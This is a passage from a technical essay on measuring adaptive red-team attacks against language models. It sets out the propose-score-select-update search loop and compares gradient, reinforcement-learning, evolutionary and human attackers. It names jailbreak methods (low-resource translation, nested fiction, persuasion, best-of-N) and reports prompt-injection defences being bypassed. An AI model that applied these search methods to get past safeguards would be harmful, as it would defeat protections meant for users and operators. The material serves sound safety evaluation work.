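Adaptive attackers follow much the same procedure whether they are programs, language models or people. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and got past all of them, most with a success rate above 90%. They describe their attacks as versions of one four-step loop: propose, score, select and update.

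### The search loop

Suppose a museum tells its chatbot not to reveal the answer to this week's quiz, and a tester wants to know whether a visitor could get it anyway. The attacker writes several questions, sends them to the chatbot, and scores each reply, perhaps giving 1 to a flat refusal, 4 to a hint that the answer is a building, and 10 to the answer itself. It picks the most promising questions to build on. Then it updates whatever it uses to write questions, such as its notes on what has worked, and starts again.

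```
INPUTS   goal, target, attacker, score function, judge, attempt budget B
STATE    history of prompts, replies and scores; pool of candidates;
         attempts used, n = 0

while n < B:
    PROPOSE   attacker writes new candidates from the pool and the history
    SCORE     for each candidate, while n < B:
                  reply = target(candidate);  n = n + 1
                  save the candidate, reply and score in the history
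                  if judge(goal, reply) = success: stop, output SUCCESS
    SELECT    keep the most promising candidates in the pool
    UPDATE    change the attacker's instructions, search settings or weights

OUTPUT   SUCCESS, or NO SUCCESS WITHIN B; plus n and the full history
```

Nasr and colleagues' description of the loop leaves the budget, the judge and the stopping rule open, so the tester has to choose them.

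The score guides the search, while the judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If a tester used the judge's yes or no as the score, the attacker would learn nothing from near misses. Nasr and colleagues warn that this essentially turns the search into a random one. In their search attack, a separate language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and the attacker also sees the target's output.

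A finer score can mislead the search. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make the target print a chosen word. It learned to raise the score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. They therefore checked by hand that their successful attacks were not exploiting the scoring. A tester who skips this check may report a weakness in the score function as a weakness in the target.

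### Four ways to search

Attackers differ in how they propose and update prompts, and in how much access they need. An attacker with white-box access has the target model's weights and can inspect its internal states. Black-box access lets the attacker see the finished reply and sometimes the probability of each token.

Gradient-based attackers need white-box access. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the attacker can calculate how to change those numbers to make a chosen reply more probable. The changed numbers rarely match a real token, so the attacker must substitute nearby tokens and test them. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. It can easily get stuck, because a small change in wording may alter the model's behaviour in ways the calculation did not predict. Nasr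 and colleagues used it against only one of the 12 defences and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker makes five attempts in a row at one goal, reading the reply and the score after each. It does this in 32 separate sessions, for 160 replies per goal. The GRPO training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to favour the kinds of prompt that scored well. The method can work from replies alone, but the scores in these experiments also used token probabilities. The tester also has to pay for training the attacker.

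The calculation inside GRPO shows where such an attacker gets stuck. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with a reward *r* of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attacker wrote 16 prompts for each goal, and each prompt received the training weight

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / *σ*,

where *r̄* is the average reward of the 16 prompts and *σ* is its standard deviation. If four prompts succeed, *r̄* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a strong target, training may therefore never get started. Scores that reward partial success make this less likely. Against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' attacker scored poorly until it found a few prompts that partly worked, and then it improved quickly.

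Search led by a language model usually doesn't change the attacker's weights. In evolutionary search, a model called the mutator rewrites or combines earlier prompts, and the program keeps the best results. Tree search revises prompts along several branches at once and drops the weak ones. Both methods need only the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. These figures exclude calls to the mutator and to the model that scores the attempts. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran evolutionary searches of 2,000 evaluations each, which typically took 18 to 22 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

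These searches get stuck when every prompt receives the same score. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) scored replies mainly by looking for refusal phrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, gave ambiguous replies to every kind of attack, so they all scored 0.4 and the search had no basis for choosing one prompt over another. A judge that could distinguish between the ambiguous replies might have helped the search progress, so its failure is weak evidence that the model was secure.

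Human attackers need only an ordinary user's access, although more feedback helps. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the target's reasoning and tool use as it responded. They succeeded at least once on every challenge, including some on which the automated search had failed.

Human attackers are expensive, and their skill and effort vary. Some participants were experts, while others were beginners or submitted many poor attempts. The incentives also affected where people searched. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200. Nasr and colleagues wanted these rules to encourage innovation, but the rules also gave participants a reason to shorten a prompt that already worked instead of looking for a different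 weakness.

### Choices that change the question

Two teams can run the same kind of search on the same target and still measure different things. The table shows how seven choices change what the search measures in the museum example.

| Choice | One setting | A different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | A model that sometimes refuses to write trick questions: can a half-hearted attacker get the answer? | A model that never refuses: can a fully committed attacker get it? |
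| Knowledge of the defence | None: can an ordinary visitor get the answer? | The chatbot's instructions and filter rules: can a former employee get it? |
| Attacker's memory | Each question written afresh: does any of several unrelated tries work? | Earlier questions and replies available: can a visitor learn from the chatbot's reactions? |
| Target's memory | A new conversation for each try: can a visitor who keeps reloading the page get the answer? | One long conversation: does the chatbot hold out against someone it has already refused? |
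| Attempt budget | Five tries: is the answer safe from a casual visitor? | 5,000 tries: is it safe from someone running a script? |
| Judge inside the loop | Accepts only the exact answer: will the chatbot print it? | Also accepts strong hints: can a visitor work it out? |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first success: is there any way to get the answer? | Use the whole budget: how many ways can this attacker find? |

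Letting an attacker see its earlier attempts can have a large effect. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a language model attacked other models in short office-style tasks, such as handling support tickets. On three tasks, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with none of 36 for an attacker without that history. Both had up to 15 attempts per run. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few tasks, but testing only with the attacker that lacked history would have made the targets look secure on them.

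Giving the target a memory, by contrast, made the attacker less successful. It succeeded in 31 of 54 runs when each attempt opened a new session, but in only 17 of 54 when the target remembered the conversation. When Jain and colleagues then adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation, it succeeded in only 8 of 54. Testers therefore can't assume that tailoring the instructions to a particular setting will make the attacker stronger.

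Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the assistant a second time on a harmless dummy task and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Their search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of this design and in 95% with it. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as someone publishes the details.

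Refusals by the attacker model are easy to overlook. Commercial models are trained not to help with attacks, so a low success rate may partly reflect these refusals. Jain and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem in their reinforcement-learning attacks by starting from a model without safety training, which most outside teams would have to find or make. A team that uses a commercial model should at least count how often it refused to write an attack.

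Researchers often cap the number of attempts to limit computing. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 for this reason, while the success rate was still rising. Their figures therefore apply to 15 attempts, and more attempts would probably have produced more successes.

Tests by human attackers depend on similar choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can significantly change what a red team finds.

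### Why coverage is hard to state

An adaptive search has neither the known list of combinations of a covering array nor the known population of a random sample. The attacker chooses new prompts based on earlier scores, so the log records the prompts tried but not what share of the target's weaknesses they represent.

A successful attacker also has good reason to keep using the same weakness. Tava used numerical representations of the text to measure how varied the attacks on each goal were before and during training. After 12 rounds of training against a fixed target, which is the normal setup in a test, about 50% of the original variety remained. The figure was 89% when the target was also learning to resist the attacks, although variety fell later.

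Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the reward, which counts success and gives no credit for a new approach. Prompts that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, so the attacker did better by staying close to what had worked. The evidence supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the study ran each condition only once and Tava attributes part of the measured decline to changes in the length of the attacks.

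If the museum's log had 200 successful questions, they might all be versions of one request for a rhyming clue. The count would show that this weakness is easy to exploit, but not that the chatbot has many weaknesses or that fixing this one would make it secure.

Random sampling allows a much stronger statement than adaptive search about what a test has missed. If exactly three types of failure appear only once in 300 randomly drawn prompts, the standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is 3/300, or 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this probability that holds no matter when the tester stops. These calculations require independent draws from a defined population, so they do not apply to the log of an adaptive attacker, which chooses each prompt based on earlier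 results.

### What a failed search is worth

If the attacker never gets the quiz answer, the chatbot may be secure or the attacker may be weak. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh these explanations. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the whole search succeeds against an unsafe target, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed search then favours the safe explanation by a factor of

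(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁).

If the search breaks 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of safe ones, a failed search multiplies the odds that the target is safe by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is substantial evidence from one search. If it breaks 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5. If it breaks both equally often, a failed search provides no evidence. A high success rate on other models is therefore not enough to make a failed search convincing.

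Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and testers rarely know the real ones. The museum can get a rough idea of *q*₁ by running the same attacker, with the same budget, on a copy of the chatbot that has a known weakness. If the attacker fails there too, its failure on the real chatbot means very little. If it succeeds, it can find that kind of weakness, but the real chatbot might have a different kind that this attacker never tries, in which case *q*₁ would be close to zero.

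A failed search is still useful when the attacker was strong and the report fully describes the search, because readers can then judge which attacks the target resisted.

### Rewarding variety and pooling attackers

Rewarding an attacker for varied prompts as well as successful ones can widen its search, but it is hard to decide what counts as varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compared ways of keeping a trained attacker's output more random. Both with one of these methods and without any, the attacker almost always framed its request as a thriller or crime story and varied only the phrasing. The paper suggests rewarding differences in strategy or meaning instead.

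Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so it should keep using several good approaches instead of settling on the best one. In practice, training is often unstable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that noisy rewards make the attacker collapse into a few kinds of attack faster, and that the search can get stuck producing gibberish. Its method compares pairs of prompts, filters out noisy rewards and favours fluent text.

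Even a varied set of prompts may cover few kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks* (2025), a GFlowNet and an attacker with a novelty reward each found prompts in only one hazard category. The paper's method, which changes the attacker's training environment during the search to push it from easy weaknesses towards harder ones, found attacks in six of 11 categories. It is unclear from this result whether the target was secure in the other five or the attacker had failed to find a way in.

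Pooling several attackers is simpler. Jain and colleagues ran three attacker models against each of three targets. The best single attacker found 15, 16 and 24 distinct successful prompts, while all three together found 25, 30 and 53. Pooling therefore found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many prompts, but used three times as many runs.

This comparison does not show that pooling helped. The pooled totals equal the total number of successful runs, so every success used a different text, and the count measures how often the attackers succeeded rather than how many weaknesses they found. With three times as many runs and the same success rate, the best attacker would have found about 45, 48 and 72 distinct prompts, more than the pool found. Different models may well find different kinds of weakness, but a fair test would give the pool and the single attacker the same number of runs and count kinds of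 weakness instead of texts.

### Keeping the best prompt in each part of a grid

Quality-diversity search builds variety into the select step. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, divides possible attacks into a grid, for example by topic and style, and keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. A new prompt can replace only the one in its own cell, so a very successful approach can't push out all the others. Nasr and colleagues used a version of MAP-Elites in their search attack, with cells based on prompt length and diversity.

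The grid makes it possible to measure the search's coverage. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) crosses risk categories with attack styles and defines coverage as the fraction of cells that are filled, so a cell can count as covered even if its best prompt barely works. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting visited cells separately from cells with a verified success. That paper studies models that grade steps of reasoning, but the distinction applies equally to attacks on a chatbot.

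The percentage of cells a search fills depends largely on how the cells are defined. Mitra's grid combined six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, and the search filled 36 of the 216 cells (16.7%) before levelling off around the 20th of 30 generations. Every prompt used the same short placeholder request, so some of the length ranges may have been impossible to reach. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) instead counts how many of six threat categories the search triggers, so a search could score 100% with one success in each category.

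Grouping prompts automatically avoids a fixed grid but creates other problems. Shelar and Desell sorted similar prompts into "species" and used these groups to choose which prompts to combine. In every version they tried, the 50 best prompts still became less varied as the search went on. The number of species was also a poor guide to what the search had found. One version typically ended with only two species but tied for the highest median score. Among its best-scoring prompts that belonged to no species, 34 of 70 came from the same starting topic. In another version with the same median score, 21 high-scoring species covered 20 topics. They recommend reporting scores, group structure, variety and topic coverage together.

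Human teams can plan coverage before they start. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares two 50-hour plans. In one, 50 testers each spend an hour on many types of attack. In the other, five experts each spend ten hours on a single type. The larger team covers more types, while the experts write harder attacks that can distinguish between well-defended models. The chapter recommends a written specification that lists the attack types, the minimum number of tests for each, the intended difficulty and the scoring rules. Without one, the team can't tell what share of the intended attacks it covered.

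Even high coverage of a well-chosen grid doesn't limit how bad the remaining weaknesses can be. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities and repaired each cell that the search reached. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst remaining severity. At 96% coverage, the worst unrepaired cell was still 62% as severe as the worst cell in the original grid. They also prove that no formula based only on the covered fraction can guarantee a lower worst case, because the search may have missed the most severe cell.

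A worst-case guarantee must account for how far untested attacks are from tested ones. If every possible attack lies within a distance *r* of a tested one, no tested attack causes harm greater than *ε*, and harm changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then no attack can cause harm greater than *ε* + *Lr*. To apply this bound, the tester would need a measure of distance between prompts that reliably tracks changes in the target's behaviour. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that the 5 × 5 grid they used on real models does not provide this, because two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning and new kinds of attack may fall outside the grid.

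## Scoring attacks so that success rates can be compared

Suppose one team attacks the museum's chatbot and reports an ASR of 65%, while a second team uses another method and reports 40%. The first method may not be better, even though its rate is higher. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when two such rates can be compared.

### Two conditions and a threat model

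Their analogy is a clinical trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the usual one, doctors treat these figures as estimates for all similar patients. The comparison would be worthless, however many patients were recruited, if the researchers measured survival after two years for the new treatment and three years for the usual one.

An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, so Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing, which two-year and three-year survival rates, for example, are not. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate.

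The tester makes the estimand explicit by writing a threat model with three parts: success criteria, a distribution of goals, and conditions. For the museum, a reply might count as a success if it names the quiz answer or narrows it to two possibilities. The distribution of goals describes which answers visitors want and how often they want each one. The conditions might be that a visitor knows nothing about the chatbot's instructions and has 20 tries.

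A test approximates the success criteria with a judge and the distribution of goals with a finite list. The tester also needs a rule for combining the judge's verdicts on single replies into a result for each goal, and many published comparisons make errors at this step.

### A comparison of one reply with 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own, Generation Exploitation, sends a harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the software picks tokens. Its success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

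For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient ran its usual 500 steps but collected only one reply. The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 replies succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single reply does. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced during its search.

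To measure how much the extra replies contributed, they then collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, two requests out of ten might succeed every time and the other eight never. The average success rate is 20%, and after 49 tries still only two requests have succeeded. At a higher temperature, each of the ten might succeed 20% of the time. The average is the same, but all ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 tries. The real shift was in the same direction but less extreme. On the smaller 7B model, the success rate of single replies also rose noticeably with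 temperature.

Extra tries can also make an attack look better than no attack. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but sent the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The 83% is only a rough benchmark because the two studies used different judges and 2.0 is an unusually high temperature. Still, studies should try the unmodified request as many times as the attack.

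### Success within K attempts

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 400, although the attack is no better.

The formula overestimates success over repeated attempts whenever the tester applies it to an average over goals of unequal difficulty. Suppose half of the museum's quiz answers leak in 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 1%, for which the formula predicts 60% success within 90 attempts. The true figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98<sup>90</sup>), or about 42%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

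Applying the formula to each goal separately avoids this error but requires accurate values of *p*. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and used the results to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. A request that failed all 100 times gets an estimated *p* of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, these predictions missed the true rate by 12 percentage points on average and were almost always too low.

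Their alternative assumes that the success probabilities of different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From a measured rate after *n* attempts, it predicts the rate after a larger number *N*:

ASR(*N*) = 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>.

The fitted distribution determines *α*, which is low when many goals are very hard. If the ASR is 80% after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, a tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of goals still unachieved, so the ASR is about 90% after 1,000. This method's average error was 1.7 points.

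Comparing two attacks after a single number of attempts can be misleading because their ranking may change with more attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in the request succeeded less often than a trained attacker called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but more often by the 15th.

Neither formula applies to an adaptive attacker, because its attempts are not independent. Its chance of success can rise during the run as it adjusts to refusals, and can fall if it gets stuck or the target becomes more likely to refuse, as happened when Jain and colleagues kept the earlier conversation in the target's context.

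The tester therefore has to run an adaptive attacker up to the largest budget of interest and record the attempt at which each goal was first achieved. The tester can then plot the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts, and compare two attackers at any budget that both curves cover. However, an attacker that plans for 100 attempts may spend the first 20 exploring, so its result at attempt 20 would understate what it could do if it had only 20 attempts.

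### Several rates called ASR

Besides the rates per attempt and per goal, some reports give a rate per scenario, where a scenario is one goal in one setting. Suppose the museum runs its chatbot in four languages, and an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of ten quiz answers in each language. That makes ten goals, 40 scenarios and 800 attempts. If 32 attempts succeed, spread over 12 scenarios and nine of the ten answers, the ASR is 4% by attempt, 30% by scenario and 90% by goal. The museum may care most about the rate by goal, since a visitor can switch languages, but a team fixing one language version needs the scenario results.

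Success rates also depend on whether an attack may use a different prompt for each goal. Suppose three prompt templates each achieve 30 out of 100 goals, with no overlap. The success rate is 90% if the attack may use all three templates, but 30% if it may use only one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers call both figures "Top-1". If a team picks the template that scores best on a set of goals and reports that score, it will tend to overstate the template's success rate on new goals.

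Comparing ASRs across kinds of harm is also risky. An ASR of 40% for fraud and 20% for violence may only mean that the fraud requests were milder. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real use, because the rates then show how often the target complies with the requests it actually receives.

### When the goals or the judge are wrong

Two success rates can be meant to estimate the same quantity and still measure it badly. Chu and colleagues' harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many only asked whether the model could do something. If the model says yes, the ASR goes up even though nothing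 harmful has happened.

The judge adds its own errors. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the real success rate is *α* (unrelated to the *α* above), the expected rate for single replies is

ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Suppose two chatbots each comply with half of the attacks, and the judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's replies correctly. On the first chatbot's replies, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the reported attack success rate is 46%. On the second's replies, the judge's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, so the reported attack success rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. The judge's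 overall accuracy would not reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its performance separately for each target and attack.

If the tester knows both error rates, they can estimate the real rate by rearranging the formula: *α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). The correction can be large. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen combination of judges misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones. A system that never gave a hazardous reply would therefore score about 38%, and a score of 45% would correspond to a real rate of about 16%. MLCommons grades each system against a fixed reference rather than treating the scores as precise. This works to the extent that the judges make similar errors on the system and the reference.

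### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench set, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The fine-tuned classifier that Huang and colleagues used gives each reply a risk score and counts any score above 0.5 as a success. The third method uses a larger model, Qwen3-30B, with instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. The model gives refusals a zero and rates every other reply twice from 1 to 5, once for how specific it is and once for how convincing it is. Under the published formula, a reply is a success if the two ratings add up to at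 least 7.

The table gives each attack's ASR by goal, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Replies per request | Keywords | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (the target rephrases the request) | up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
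| DeepInception (nested science fiction) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 1, after 250 steps | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 1, after 100 steps | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack (20 harmful examples first) | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unchanged request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

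Translating the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani ranks first of the eight under keyword matching but last under the model judge, where it does worse than sending the request unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal.

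The judges differ in more than strictness. The classifier gives translation a far higher success rate than the model judge does, but gives DeepInception, which asks for a story, no successes. The judges also handled multiple replies differently. Keyword matching counted a success if any reply lacked a refusal phrase, a separate scorer chose the reply for the classifier, and the highest score counted for the model judge. Differences between the columns therefore reflect how replies were selected as well as how they were judged.

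In a second experiment, on Vicuna with the model judge, changing the budget and search structure reversed the ranking of two attacks. DeepInception originally scored 32% with one reply per request, and rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When DeepInception got five replies per request and rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting lost starting points as well as replies, so the experiment cannot show which loss mattered more. If every request had the same 32% chance of success, five independent tries would have given DeepInception about 85%, so its score of 66% fits the earlier point that requests differ in difficulty.

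For the third experiment, they sent Llama 2-7B each unchanged request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one reply per request, the ASR for this model had been zero under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the model judge. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Based on a rough manual check, the ASR was about 42%. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

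The study is limited by its small target models, two of which are old, and by its use of only 50 requests. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment and do not claim statistical significance, although gaps of 32 and 50 points are unlikely to come only from the choice of requests. They also had no independent reference labels, so they could show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. Qwen3-30B, the final judge, also guided the search in PAIR and wrote the prompts for PAP, the attack it ranked first. It is unknown whether this overlap helped PAP.

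### How picking the best reply multiplies judge errors

A judge's false positives accumulate as a team collects more replies, just as real successes do. Suppose the museum's chatbot never gives away an answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. A team that collects one reply for each of 100 goals will report about one success. A team that collects 50 replies per goal and counts a goal as achieved if the judge flags any of them will report about 40, because 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> is 39.5%. The second team's attack would appear almost 39 percentage points more successful solely because of the judge's errors.

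Real judges often have false positive rates above 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. The table shows the share of goals that would appear achieved at these rates if no attack ever worked.

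| False positive rate | 1 reply | 10 replies | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 3.9% | 4% | 33% | 86% |
| 5.8% | 6% | 45% | 95% |

These figures assume independent errors and probably overstate the problem. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so the errors cluster in some goals. Plain refusals are also easier to judge than the replies in Mu's sets, one of which excluded refusals.

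The same effect appears in very large samples of real replies. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two judges score the same 12 million replies from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian classified 4.4% of them as unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%. In a related run of four million replies, he labelled 500 by hand and estimated that only 14% of the replies Granite counted as successful attacks were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest prompts, only two of the 97 labelled replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, so almost all the successes it counted there were errors. HarmBench, the stricter judge, missed more of the harmful replies. Of those that at least one judge flagged, it caught 30% and Granite 85%.

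These errors can change which attack seems best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels for more than 6,000 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest ASR of all the attacks. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful, best-of-N had the lowest. This correction can lower an ASR too much, because an attack succeeds on a goal if even one of the flagged replies is really harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

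A search that uses the judge's scores makes the problem worse, because it can find replies that the judge wrongly scores as successes. Nasr and colleagues' attacker, for example, raised its score by repeating a string. If the same judge also decides the final result, it will repeat its errors from the search. A separate final judge can catch those errors only if it makes different ones. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, choosing the best reply with a separate scoring model lowered the ASR only slightly. But that model had the same kind of training as the final judge, on similar data, so the two probably shared many errors.

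*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) separates search from final scoring more fully. A fast scorer guides the search and determines when it stops. Five models from five companies then judge each apparent success again, and at least four must agree that the reply is harmful. The researchers keep every verdict, so others can apply a different rule. Requiring four votes should remove many false positives, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so human reviewers should also label a sample.

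A second panel cannot recover successes that the fast scorer missed, because it reviews only the replies the scorer flagged. It also cannot undo an early stop. If the scorer ends the search on a false positive at attempt three, the panel will reject that reply and the goal will count as a failure, even though attempt ten might have succeeded. The search should therefore continue until the final judge confirms a flagged reply or the budget runs out.

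### What two rates must share

Two ASRs can be subtracted when everything except what is being compared is the same. Comparing attacks requires the same target, and comparing targets requires the same attacker. The table lists the other conditions and what a tester can do when one isn't met.

| Condition | Example of a mismatch | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | One team accepts a strong hint, the other only the exact answer | Judge both sets of saved replies again by one standard |
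| Goals | One list contains much easier requests | Compare only the goals that both teams tried |
| Unit and aggregation | One rate is by attempt, the other by goal | Recalculate both from the verdicts on single replies |
| Attempt budget and stopping rule | One attack had 50 replies per goal, the other one | Compare the curves at a budget that both reached |
| Access and knowledge | One attacker had read the filter rules | Run one of the tests again |
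| Settings | One team ran the target at temperature 0, the other at 1 | Run one of the tests again |
| Judge errors | The judge flags 30% of one side's harmless replies and 16% of the other's | Label a sample from each side by hand and correct both rates |

Two attacks can collect the same number of replies but take different amounts of effort. Greedy Coordinate Gradient may collect one reply after hundreds of optimisation steps, and PAIR calls a second model to write its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend counting these calls and computations separately. A claim that one attack takes less effort than another also requires those counts to be comparable.

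Most of the repairs need the individual replies and verdicts, which published results often lack. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because others' saved logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A tester who has results for each goal can also pair them by goal, as when comparing two versions of a target on a fixed set, and calculate an interval for the difference in success rates.

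## How results differ between static suites and adaptive attackers

Most published comparisons find that attackers succeed more often when they can learn from the target's replies. The difference ranges from zero in some tests to nearly 100 percentage points. Nearly all of these studies concern prompt injection, the email assistant's main risk.

### Twelve defences that had done well on static tests

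Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences whose original papers had mostly reported ASRs near zero. Those papers had used stored attacks or general search methods with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their search had an ASR of 96% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, compared with a reported 2% on a static benchmark. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to resist harmful requests.

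They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an assistant carries out simulated office tasks and reads data containing planted instructions. The static attack used a single stored template, while the adaptive attack used an evolutionary search limited to 800 replies per case. For both attacks, an automatic check determined whether the assistant had carried out the planted instruction. The table gives the ASR by case for two of the four models on 80 selected cases.

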